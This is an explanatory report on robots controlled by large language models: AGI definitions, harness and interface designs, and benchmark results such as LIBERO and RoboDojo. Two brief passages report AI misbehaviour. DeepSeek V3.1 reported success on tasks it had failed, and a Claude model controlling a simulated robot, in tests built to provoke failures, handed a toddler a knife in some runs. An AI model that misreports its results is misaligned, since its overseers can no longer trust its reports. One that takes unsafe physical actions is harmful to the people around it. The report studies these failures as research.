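# Robots controlled by large language models as a route to general intelligence: how they work, what they can do, and the objections

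## The proposal and what it would have to show

A large language model is a neural network, trained mainly on text and now also on images and code, that produces text, programs or requests to other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. These models have no bodies. Robots do, but for most of the field's history they had almost no knowledge beyond the task their programmers had in mind. Since about 2022 engineers have been combining the two, and some researchers see the result as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to learn and perform well across the range of tasks people can do. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the supporters' case in *Towards General Embodied Intelligence*. They write that language models are fluent but "fundamentally disembodied", while robots move well but decide poorly, so each could make up for the other's weakness.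 People disagree about whether general intelligence has to include physical tasks, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

### The parts and their names

Suppose someone asks a robot to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Cameras supply pictures of the room. Sensors measure how far each joint has turned, and motors move the joints. The arm ends in an end-effector, usually a gripper. The language model runs elsewhere, usually in a data centre, and the robot reaches it over an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The robot has its own API, which a program can use to fetch the latest camera image or close the gripper.

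The harness is the software that connects the model to the robot. It feeds the model observations, carries out its tool calls and keeps its notes. A tool call is a request in a fixed format that other software can execute. For example, the harness sends the model a photograph of the counter, the joint readings and the order for coffee. The model returns a tool call, say to move the gripper ten centimetres towards the cupboard handle. The harness passes that target to the motors, takes a new photograph and sends it to the model. This loop repeats until the coffee is on the table or someone ends the attempt.

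In some systems, a separate policy chooses the robot's movements instead of the language model. A policy is any rule, usually a trained network, that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy trained on robot demonstrations that maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. The language model then only has to give the VLA an instruction such as "pick up the kettle". The demonstrations take a lot of labour. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day steering a humanoid through pouring the same cup of coffee. In direct control, the language model chooses each movement target itself, with no trained robot policy between it and the motors. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson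 and colleagues (2026) call the recent success of off-the-shelf language models at direct control perhaps the most surprising development in the field, and cite results in which OpenAI's Astra beat the best VLAs at handling objects.

The division of labour affects what a success can prove. If a VLA that has practised ten thousand pours does the pouring, a success is evidence that the language model can plan the task, but not that it can pour.

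A zero-shot attempt is one made without demonstrations of the task or training on it. The model's training text will still have included many accounts of making coffee, so a zero-shot attempt at that task can draw on relevant information. In-context learning is improvement from examples, notes or feedback placed in the model's input, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. If the first pot overflows, the harness can add a note about the water level and the second attempt may go better, but the improvement is lost if the note is deleted.

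The remaining two terms come from philosophy as much as from engineering. Embodiment means having a body that senses the world and changes it by acting. Grounding is the connection that makes a word or internal symbol about something in the world, as "hot" is about the side of the kettle.

Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes how roboticists rushed to connect ChatGPT to their machines after OpenAI released it in late 2022. Levatas, a Florida company, put together a robot dog that took spoken orders on industrial sites. Google had already shown SayCan, in which a language model picked from a list of things the robot could do. Ishika Singh, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, wanted a robot that could make dinner from what it found in an unfamiliar fridge. Others quickly raised doubts. Stefanie Tellex of Brown University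 said, half joking, that "the language understanding is amazing, and the robots suck". The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the models too prone to misunderstanding to be safe inside a robot, and Singh's own supervisor, Jesse Thomason, stopped a proposal to put them into assistive technology for elderly people. These judgements were about the models and robots of 2022 and 2023 and may not apply to those of 2026.

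### Three claims that need different evidence

Supporters of combining language models with robots tend to treat three claims as one: that the combination makes robots useful, that it supplies something language models lack, and that it leads to general intelligence. Any one of these could be true even if the other two were false.

Usefulness is the easiest to test. The test needs success rates, times and costs for real chores, in homes that the developer did not pick, compared with the best alternative, whether a conventional robot or a person. A video can't show how often a robot fails. In December 2026 the start-up Tau Robotics showed a humanoid cooking its founder a burger and tidying up afterwards in a single take, which the company had sped up fourfold, as Edwards (2026) notes in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*. Experts interviewed for CBS News' *Are humanoid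 robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, in August 2026, expected wide adoption in homes to take years. Past forecasts in this field have tended to be too optimistic; Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall a Wall Street analyst who in 1983 put the real market for personal robots ten years off. Good behaviour in text also doesn't show that a model will behave well when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave Claude models six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always acted well in writing, but when one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, controlled the robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team had designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate everyday rates, but the gap between the written and simulated conditions is real.

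The claim that a body supplies a missing ingredient is much harder to support, and a successful robot may even count against it. If a language model with fixed weights makes coffee zero-shot, then whatever it needed for the job was already in it, and the body only let it use that knowledge. Stronger evidence would come from comparing two copies of a model, one trained on experience gained through a body and the other on an equal amount of extra video or text, so that more data alone couldn't explain the result. The embodied copy would have to do better on questions that need no body to answer, such as which way a half-full kettle will swing when tipped. This test could detect missing knowledge. It could not detect missing grounding in the philosophical sense, because two models could answer every question alike and still differ in whether their words are about anything.

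To show that robots are a route to general intelligence, researchers must first choose a defensible definition of general intelligence. The evidence must then show that the whole system meets that definition and that having a body helped it do so. If the model would have met the definition without a body, its success doesn't support the claim that robots are a route.

### Definitions with and without a body

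Most definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. The best-known survey of them, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023), reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes a scale with two dimensions, performance (how well a system does a task, compared with skilled adults) and generality (over how many tasks it does so). "Competent AGI", the level Morris and colleagues think closest to what most people have meant by the term, requires at least the median skilled adult's performance on most cognitive (non-physical) tasks. They treat learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites, but not physical ability, although it increases a system's generality. They add that if some world knowledge turns out to need a body, embodiment may be critical to some paths towards AGI even though it isn't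 part of the definition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about excluding physical skills. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores ten abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage, each worth ten per cent of the total. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. The score leaves out motor skill and touch because it is meant to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The closest it comes to testing movement is measuring how quickly and accurately the AI moves a pointer, such as a virtual mouse.

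This is reasonable, since nobody thinks a paralysed person has lost any general intelligence. But the psychology behind the score does not require this choice. Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. An appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a standard list of sixteen broad abilities from that tradition, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities. A newer Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), includes control of a body or of robotic actuators, but only as one item under "generation", one of its ten faculties. It mentions touch as useful for a cooking system but does not discuss it in detail.

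Other writers have proposed tests that require a body. In 1991, the philosopher Stevan Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, which extends Turing's test of conversation to the full set of robotic capacities (*The MacGyver Test*, 2017). In 2010, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test, in which a machine must go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee (*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). Marcus later listed five tasks for a would-be AGI, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues fairly object that passing such a task would hardly show that a system is an AGI, though failing it may show that it is not.

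Forecasters also have a test that involves a robot. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets four conditions, one of which is general robotic ability, tested by assembling a scale model. The system must also be "unified", which rules out a set of separate programs under one label. According to the wording in Andy Matuschak's notes, it should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on a question-and-answer task, or to report its progress aloud and identify objects while it builds. A companion question, Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, has no robotic condition. In late October 2025, the forecasters' estimate was October 2027 for the version without a robot and June 2033 for the version with one. The two questions differ in other ways, so the gap of more than five years is not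 due only to the robotic condition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reports a 50 per cent chance by 2033 as of February 2026, calls that condition too strict, because robotics lags behind and an AI could do remote office jobs or help with research without it.

These definitions give different weight to the same robot result. In September 2026 the American company Figure AI presented Helix 2.5, a trained robot policy, and reported that its humanoids had cleaned 30 San Francisco homes that were new to them. (Bernard (2026), in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*, adds that the cleaning went almost without a hitch.) This adds nothing to a system's score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. For Morris and colleagues it makes the system more general but is not required for general intelligence, and for Burnell and colleagues it bears mainly on part of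 one faculty. It matters much more to anyone who agrees with Wozniak or Marcus, since they ask for work in a stranger's home. OpenAI's charter speaks of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which could include cleaning, though Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021 and so probably did not have physical work in mind. The definitions also disagree about results outside robotics, since GPT-5's full marks in mathematics do not count towards the coffee test.

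*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that a claim to have reached AGI can be judged only against a stated family of definitions. So no one can check a report that a robot result is "progress towards AGI" unless the report defines AGI.

### More than a bag of tricks

A sceptic can accept every demonstration and still object that the robot has only a collection of separately acquired procedures, each of which works only near the situations its builders had in mind. *Physical AI* (2026) accepts that neither a larger repertoire nor a larger model establishes generality. It says a general physical system must work across tasks, environments and bodies, and acquire further competence when its knowledge runs out, without a redesign for each task. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) likewise grades robots on five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars, and places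 machines that stay within predefined tasks and skill libraries near the bottom. The sceptic's objection can be broken into four checks.

*New tasks.* The coffee robot should cope when its owner hands it a moka pot instead of the usual machine. Scientific American describes an early example in which Princeton researchers used GPT-3's descriptions of 27 tools to help train a simulated arm. Given an unfamiliar crowbar, a conventionally trained arm reached for the curved end, while the arm trained with the descriptions lifted it by the long end. It is easy to find a task the robot has never done, but much harder to say whether the task is new to the language model, which has been trained on much of the internet.

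One test is to move the same model to a new body, such as from a single arm with a two-finger gripper to a humanoid with hands. A stored sequence of joint angles would be useless after the move, but knowledge of what a handle is for should still apply. The test should measure how much new training or hand-written software the move requires.

*Combining skills and recovering from error.* Making coffee takes perhaps ten steps. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the robot cannot recover from a failure, it completes the task only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it notices each failure and gets one more try at the same odds, the figure rises to about 97.5 per cent. This assumes that every mistake can be undone, which is not true of some, such as smashing the cup. A robot may therefore have every separate skill and still be poor at making coffee, largely because it fails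 to notice when something has gone wrong.

If a robot's language model gives it general intelligence, a better model should improve many of the robot's abilities at once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the standard psychological model of human abilities puts a single general factor above the broad abilities, and that an extreme weakness in one of them usually impairs the whole person. In a collection of separate skills, by contrast, a better pouring routine does nothing to help the robot search the cupboards. The test is to replace the language model with its successor, leave the robot, the harness and any trained policy unchanged, and see whether pouring, searching and recovering all improve together. The other parts must stay the same because a sharper camera would also improve many abilities, and nobody would call that an increase in intelligence. The harness is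 the most likely source of confusion. Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to test whole systems, admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness around it.

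## How a language model is connected to a robot

A language model may have to send a robot anything from a command such as "pick up the plate" to a turning force for every motor. A model that looks skilful when it only has to name the task can look helpless when it has to set the forces itself.

### One turn of the loop

"Put the plate on the stove" is a task from LIBERO, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) of simulated kitchen chores. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic's models and several others did on LIBERO. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its harness in more detail, so the example here uses a similar harness for the plate task. The distances in the example are made up.

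Every call to the model begins with text that stays the same throughout the attempt: a description of the robot's body, the rules of interaction, the task with its scoring stages, and the definitions of the tools. A text history of earlier observations, notes, tool calls and results follows. The current observation comes last and consists of three colour images, the position and orientation of the gripper, the joint angles, and the number of control steps left. The harness keeps only the two latest sets of images and never sends depth measurements or the coordinates of objects. The model therefore has to work out from the images, for example, that a white disc is the plate and that it lies about 15 centimetres below the gripper.

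The model then reasons in text. It might write that a gripper can't lift a flat plate by the middle and should grip the rim. It has to finish by calling one of two tools, either `move_eef`, which sets a target for the end-effector, or `give_up`, which ends the attempt. Here it calls `move_eef` to target a point 42 centimetres forward, 18 to the left and 12 above the counter, with the gripper open and pointing down.

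Ordinary software with no learned parts then takes over. If the target is invalid, for instance because the arm can't reach it, the software returns an error, the robot stays still and the model tries again from the same images. Otherwise, the software calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper at the target (inverse kinematics), plans a path to those angles and converts the path into commands, at 25 a second. Zhang and colleagues warn that the path is not guaranteed to avoid collisions, so the arm may knock over a glass on the way.

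After the robot moves, the harness sends the model new images and the arrival error, which is the difference between the target position and the one the gripper reached. If the gripper stopped eight millimetres too high, the model can choose a lower target next time. The task takes perhaps eight turns if nothing goes wrong: approach, lower, grip, lift, carry, lower, release, withdraw. Zhang and colleagues allowed 100 model calls per attempt by default. The simulator determines whether the plate is on the stove, regardless of what the model reports.

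Some harnesses also limit how far the robot can move before the model gets a new observation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes one in which the gripper can move at most two centimetres and turn at most 0.1 radians (about six degrees) per control step, at 25 steps a second. Each request lasts at most ten steps, so the gripper can travel no more than 20 centimetres, in 0.4 seconds, before the next request. Carrying a plate 30 centimetres takes at least two requests.

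The software in this loop contains no information about plates or stoves, so the model has to recognize the objects, plan the task and choose every target position. More abstract interfaces leave less of this work to the model.

### Choosing from a list of skills

In the most abstract interface, the model chooses from a list of skills the robot already has. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) tested the best-known version, Google's SayCan, on a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had trained skills for an office kitchen, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". A language model of that time could explain how people deal with a spill, but it had no information about what this robot could do in this kitchen, so it might suggest a vacuum cleaner when there was none.

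SayCan scores every skill on the menu by multiplying two probabilities:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction and the steps so far) × P(the skill will succeed, given what the robot now senses)

The language model supplies the probability that a skill is useful. The program reads off how much probability the model assigns to each skill's description as the next line of the plan, rather than letting the model write a plan freely. The probability that the skill will succeed comes from a value function, a separate network that takes the camera image as input. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. The reward was 1 if the skill worked and 0 if it did not, so the expected reward equals the chance of success. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each skill, the robot carries out the skill with the highest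 product, and the program adds that skill to the plan. The scoring then repeats until "done" has the highest product. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress.

Suppose the instruction is "put the plate on the stove" and the robot is across the room from the plate.

| Skill | Useful next step | Will succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the plate | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
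| Find the plate | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the stove | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

If the robot used only the language model's score, it would try to pick up the plate before reaching it and close its gripper on air. With the product of the two scores, it goes to find the plate first. Once it reaches the plate, "pick up the plate" might have the highest score, at 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68.

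Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, and human raters judged the results. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84 per cent of instructions and carried out 74 per cent. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81 and 60 per cent, so the change of room affected execution much more than planning. Without the value function, the rate of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67 per cent. It fell most, from 64 to 18 per cent, for instructions whose right next step depended on the robot's current situation.

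Ahn and colleagues also ran an early version of the swap test, in which the language model changes and the robot stays the same. When they replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller model, correct plans fell from 84 to 70 per cent and successful executions from 74 to 61 per cent. The better language model improved the robot's performance, but only on tasks that its fixed list of skills could cover. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

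Current models control a robot by choosing from a set of tools, each of which returns a message about the result. Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, gave four language models a simulated robot in a two-room home, with tools such as Look-Around, Move-To, Grab and Place. A message might say, for example, that an action had failed because the shelf was already full. Three of the models put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard every time, and the fourth succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts. Swapping the mug and the cube was harder, because the robot could hold only one object at a time and had to put the other down somewhere else. Success rates for the swap ranged from 44 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 100 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet, though Claude had only 16 attempts. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success every time, including for the quarter of swaps it had failed.

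These tests measure little besides planning, because the simulator gave the models a written description of where everything was and attached an object to the arm as soon as the arm came close. Even so, Claude took between 30 and 150 seconds to answer each request.

### Writing a program

A menu can't express "move the plate left until it clears the kettle" unless someone has already put that on the menu. A program can. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had OpenAI's Codex, a language model for code, write short Python programs that called the robot's API. Some of the functions in the API dealt with perception, such as one that returned the position of a named object. Others moved the robot. For the plate, a program in this style might look like this:

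```
while distance(get_pos("plate"), get_pos("stove")) > 0.05:
    put_first_on_second("plate", "stove")
```

The robot keeps trying until the plate is within five centimetres of the middle of the stove. The model writes the program once and a computer near the robot runs it, so the checks and repeats need no further calls to the model. If the program uses an undefined function, as `distance` might be here, the harness prompts the model to write it. Before running any code, the harness rejects code that imports other software or uses Python's commands for running arbitrary text as code.

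Liang and colleagues compared these programs with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, on a simulated table of coloured blocks and bowls. With new objects and new instructions, the programs succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at multi-step tasks and 62 per cent at spatial ones, such as putting blocks in a diagonal line. CLIPort almost never succeeded at either. On spatial tasks it had trained for, however, CLIPort succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts, compared with 89 per cent for the programs. Language made the programs flexible, but their physical skill came from functions the researchers had supplied, such as `put_first_on_second`. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their robots could do only what the available functions allowed, and doubted that the system could "build a house with the blocks".

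Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measured how much such hand-made building blocks contribute. They tested 12 language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. In the easiest condition, the models had convenient functions designed by engineers and exact object positions from the simulator. In the second, they had to locate the objects through cameras. In the third, they also lost the convenient functions and had only low-level ones, such as an inverse kinematics solver and a tool that outlines an object in an image. In the hardest, they no longer had examples of how to use those functions. Average success fell with each removal, only partly because programs crashed.

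Seven of the researchers also wrote programs for the tasks, using the same functions, and averaged 88.5 per cent. No model scored that high on its first attempt with the low-level functions. The comparison favours the humans, because they could debug their programs before scoring, while each model had one try.

The models recovered much of the loss when they got feedback after each attempt and could revise their code. With feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with the low-level functions as with the convenient ones. Sending the raw camera image after each attempt gave worse results than sending only the program's printed output and error messages, while adding a written description of what had changed in the scene gave better ones. Fu and colleagues also had Gemini pick out functions that kept recurring in successful programs, and made a library of nine of them. With this library, written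 feedback and several drafts per turn, their system equalled or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

So a model can write some of its own building blocks, which counts against the view that engineers supply all the competence in advance. The robot is still far from reliable. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that moves the objects or changes the instruction, the same system succeeded in 12 to 26 per cent of attempts, depending on the test. The VLAs in the comparison almost never succeeded when the instruction changed. When only the positions changed, the best of them, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, did somewhat better than the programs on two of the three sets of tasks.

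Small models can learn to write such programs too. Fu and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights by rewarding programs that worked in simulation. On a real arm, training raised the model's success rate at stacking one cube on another from 12 to 76 per cent, measured over 25 trials, compared with 84 per cent for a program written by a human.

Writing programs still helps much stronger models. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 700 simulated tasks in October 2026, once with separate tool calls and once with programs. Both versions had the same underlying functions and trained policies. Programs raised success from 63.1 to 71.7 per cent. On tasks that both versions solved, programs cut the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7 and the average cost from $1.63 to $0.74. In one task, both versions dropped a moka pot that they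 were supposed to put on a stove. The version with separate tool calls failed, but the one that wrote programs computed the tilt of the lid from the camera data, turned the pot upright and set it over the burner.

Si and colleagues used no trained policy on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The model's programs succeeded in 51.6 per cent of attempts, 2.3 times the rate when the same model controlled the robots directly. Part of that advantage comes from a small library of geometric functions that the researchers wrote for the purpose.

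### Steering a trained policy

Another way to reduce what the language model has to do is to let a trained policy make the movements while the model directs it. On a four-legged robot, the model sends a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and the policy moves the legs to match. On an arm, the policy is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which proposes each movement. The language model can accept the proposal, edit it or replace it with its own.

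*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compares Astra alone with Astra supervising π0.5 on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. The pair scored 62.60 on a scale that gives credit for partial completion, against 37.81 for Astra alone. The robot followed π0.5 in 85.6 per cent of control steps, and Astra generated or corrected the other 14.4 per cent. These percentages don't measure how much each contributed to the result, since a single correction can save an attempt. Astra alone did better at sorting objects into classes, scoring 100 against the pair's 71, so adding π0.5 sometimes made performance worse.

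### Movement targets, motor torques and the problem of time

When the model chooses end-effector targets, as in the plate example, inverse kinematics still translates them into joint angles. In the least abstract setup, the model sets the torque, or turning force, at each joint. It must coordinate 12 joints on the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, or 29 on the Unitree G1 humanoid. Gravity keeps pulling on the robot while the model computes the next torques.

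Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes roughly 83 commands a second (one every 12 milliseconds). Without reasoning, the models they tested produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second (one every 2.5 to 5 seconds). That is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow, and a stumbling humanoid would fall long before the second command arrived. To test the models' control of legs, the team had to pause the simulation during each call to the model. Their results for step-by-step balance therefore show what the models might do if they were fast enough, and no current robot could reproduce them.

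Delay matters much less for an arm on a table, which can hold its position and wait. Calls with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds without reasoning, so the eight turns of the plate task would take between 40 seconds and two minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 at high reasoning typically took 15 to 60 seconds a turn, or two to eight minutes for the whole task. That is slow but workable if no one else moves the plate.

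A program or a trained policy avoids the problem of the model's slowness because it runs close to the robot, at whatever rate the motors need. The model's speed then limits only how often it can change the program or redirect the policy. This advantage of the more abstract interfaces doesn't depend on the model's intelligence. Even a model that understood balance perfectly would be too slow, at today's speeds, to keep the robot upright by sending each torque itself.

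The language model can also train a separate neural network, called a policy, to control the robot. In Anthropic's version, the language model writes the reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour, and chooses the network's size and shape and the training schedule. A standard reinforcement learning program then runs many simulated attempts and adjusts the network to raise the score. After training, the policy controls the robot without further help from the language model. The language model does the job of a robotics engineer in this arrangement. It must choose well what to reward, but it does not have to react when the robot stumbles. Anything the robot learns about walking is stored in the policy's weights, not the language model's.

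### What Anthropic's tests found

*Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published on 9 July 2026, compares these interfaces across many bodies. Berman and colleagues tested six Claude models and six from OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. The simpler bodies were a pendulum to balance, a hopping robot and TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game the team invented so that it could not have been in any model's training data. The team also used simulated versions of the Go2, the G1 and the seven-jointed Franka Panda arm, as well as a physical Go2. Depending on the task, the models sent commands step by step, wrote a Python controller, steered a trained policy or trained a new one.

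The composite scores ran from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Each score is a normalised average over the bodies and tasks, excluding joystick-style navigation, so it can be used to rank the models but is not a success rate. Results also varied widely between interfaces, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and Mythos Preview could write a Python controller that kept the robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, the length of the test. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good controllers but did far worse when they had to command the motors directly. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position.

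On the pendulum and TwinFlipper, newer Claude models mostly did no better than older ones at the first attempt, but they did better on later attempts because they changed their approach more effectively after failing. Nearly all the models did worse when they trained policies for these simple bodies than when they wrote controllers. The exception was GPT-5.4 on TwinFlipper, where it was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy. With four hours of training for the legged robots, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the best policies.

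In direct manipulation, the models controlled the Panda arm by specifying each movement of its end effector. They completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of LIBERO attempts, and Mythos Preview did best. They often reached or touched the right object before failing. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks, because Opus made more mistakes and spent more moves correcting them.

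#### A compass and a cursor

Simple additions reduced some of the failures. For navigation with the robot dog, the team added a compass, a line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees. It improved performance for every model and setting they tried. For the arm, they added a cursor, a small red cross that the model could move around the gripper camera's image to identify the object at that point and get its distance. On a set of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's successes from 3 to 16 out of 50 attempts (6 to 32 per cent).

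Coloured depth maps and outlines of the objects made little difference, although a depth map also shows distances. The models evidently had trouble working out exact positions from pictures, and a number they could request was more useful than another picture. The 5.5 per cent is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of physical understanding, because a model may have a sound plan for moving the plate and still miss it by three centimetres. More reasoning usually didn't help either. Mythos Preview's navigation score rose from 40.2 to 54.1 out of 100 between its low and maximum reasoning settings, but the Opus models' scores hardly changed.

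#### Supervising MolmoAct

The team also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a VLA. On the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, which MolmoAct could handle, every pair did much better than the language model alone. The pairs did worse than MolmoAct alone because the language models overrode good proposals from it. Mythos Preview did worse here than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it intervened too often.

Berman and colleagues then devised three new tasks in the same scenes, none of which MolmoAct could complete. The older Claude models and GPT-5.4 still followed MolmoAct fairly closely. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less, which suggests that they had detected that it was failing, though they mostly could not complete the tasks themselves. Only Mythos Preview completed a substantial share. Its readiness to intervene had hurt its performance on familiar tasks but may well have helped on new ones.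 The test had only 36 attempts per model, and any success would beat MolmoAct's score of zero. Still, the language model contributed something in these cases that the trained policy lacked, and they are better evidence of such a contribution than a high score on tasks the policy had already mastered.

#### Memory and the office corridor

To test how much the models used the history of an attempt, the team deleted most of it. They kept the first ten turns, which contained the basic conventions, and either the last twelve or the last six. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse on LIBERO, and some weaker models improved. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the last few steps. The tasks may partly explain this, since a fixed camera over a kitchen counter shows nearly everything a model needs to know.

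Navigation depends more on memory. In one test, a model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to send all its commands in advance, without a camera. Practice runs helped every model, and Mythos Preview did well after just one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after twenty practice runs. They had apparently learned a particular sequence of commands rather than a general way to turn maps into routes.

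The physical robot dog had similar trouble. The team asked several models to walk it once around the office corridors using only its camera, and tried various harnesses and aids. Every model failed. Some walked past the opening to the next corridor. Others wrongly reported that they had turned into a corridor, then turned again. Models that did get round a corner often turned too far or not far enough and ended up heading back. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot. These trials were informal and didn't measure success rates, but the complete failure to walk the route is still informative because a visitor to the office could do it easily. The trained policy controlled the walking, so the failure was in seeing and remembering, which the language model handled.

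Stronger models followed within two months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Within weeks, Zhang and colleagues reported that under direct control it outranked all 40 trained policies on RoboDojo's public leaderboard, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5, succeeded in less than 1% of attempts with the same harness.

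## How well general-purpose models control robots, and what stops them

In October 2025 Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, a test in which a language model had to find a block of butter in an office and deliver it. The robot was a vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser scanner for measuring distances. The model steered it with simple commands, such as going forward, turning or driving to a given spot, so it did not have to control an arm. Andon Labs tried six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, according to eWeek's *Glimpse Into the Chaotic Mind of an AI-Powered Vacuum*. The best scored 40 per cent. People steering the robot in the same way from a computer averaged 95 per cent.

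The models often made movements that were too large and then lost track of where they were. For example, when Claude had to work out which of several packages probably held the butter (one had a snowflake on it), it turned one way, overshot, turned back, and became so disoriented that it decided to return to its base.

Andon Labs had chosen a vacuum cleaner to test planning separately from movement. Its researchers thought language models would probably never have to choose gripper positions and joint angles, because they expected other networks to keep doing that. That forecast was wrong within a year, and the Butter-Bench scores are out of date too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test from November 2026 in which every model walked a simulated humanoid to its goal in every attempt, without moving any of the packages around it. This is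 easier than finding butter in a real office, so the result can't replace a new Butter-Bench score. Still, the hardest part of the autumn 2026 tests was usually handling objects, which Butter-Bench had left out.

### Forty-two tasks on RoboDojo

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared language models with trained robot policies on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task 50 times and could act only by setting targets for the robot's two end-effectors. It succeeded in 22.48 per cent of attempts, compared with 19.34 per cent for DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88 per cent and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92 per cent, though the team gave DeepSeek-Flash only ten attempts per task because of the cost.

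All three language models used the same harness and the same software for turning targets into motion, so neither can explain a difference of about 25-fold. This comparison is close to replacing a robot's language model with its successor and changing nothing else. GPT-5.5 never succeeded in three of RoboDojo's five task categories. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 in all five, though by very different amounts.

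The comparison with the trained policies is less controlled, because the language models received a written description of each task and its scoring stages from RoboDojo's documentation and the policies did not. Astra's lead is also uneven across categories, as the success rates show.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra (%) | DM0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50 | 10.95 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 |
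| Long tasks | 8.25 | 19.50 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00 | 2.08 |

The overall figure is the simple average of the five categories. Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would lead Astra by 23.7 to 20.4 per cent. Another policy, GalaxeaVLA, beat both on precision (20.42 per cent) and long tasks (32.25 per cent). Astra beat every trained policy on average, but in three of the five categories at least one trained policy beat it.

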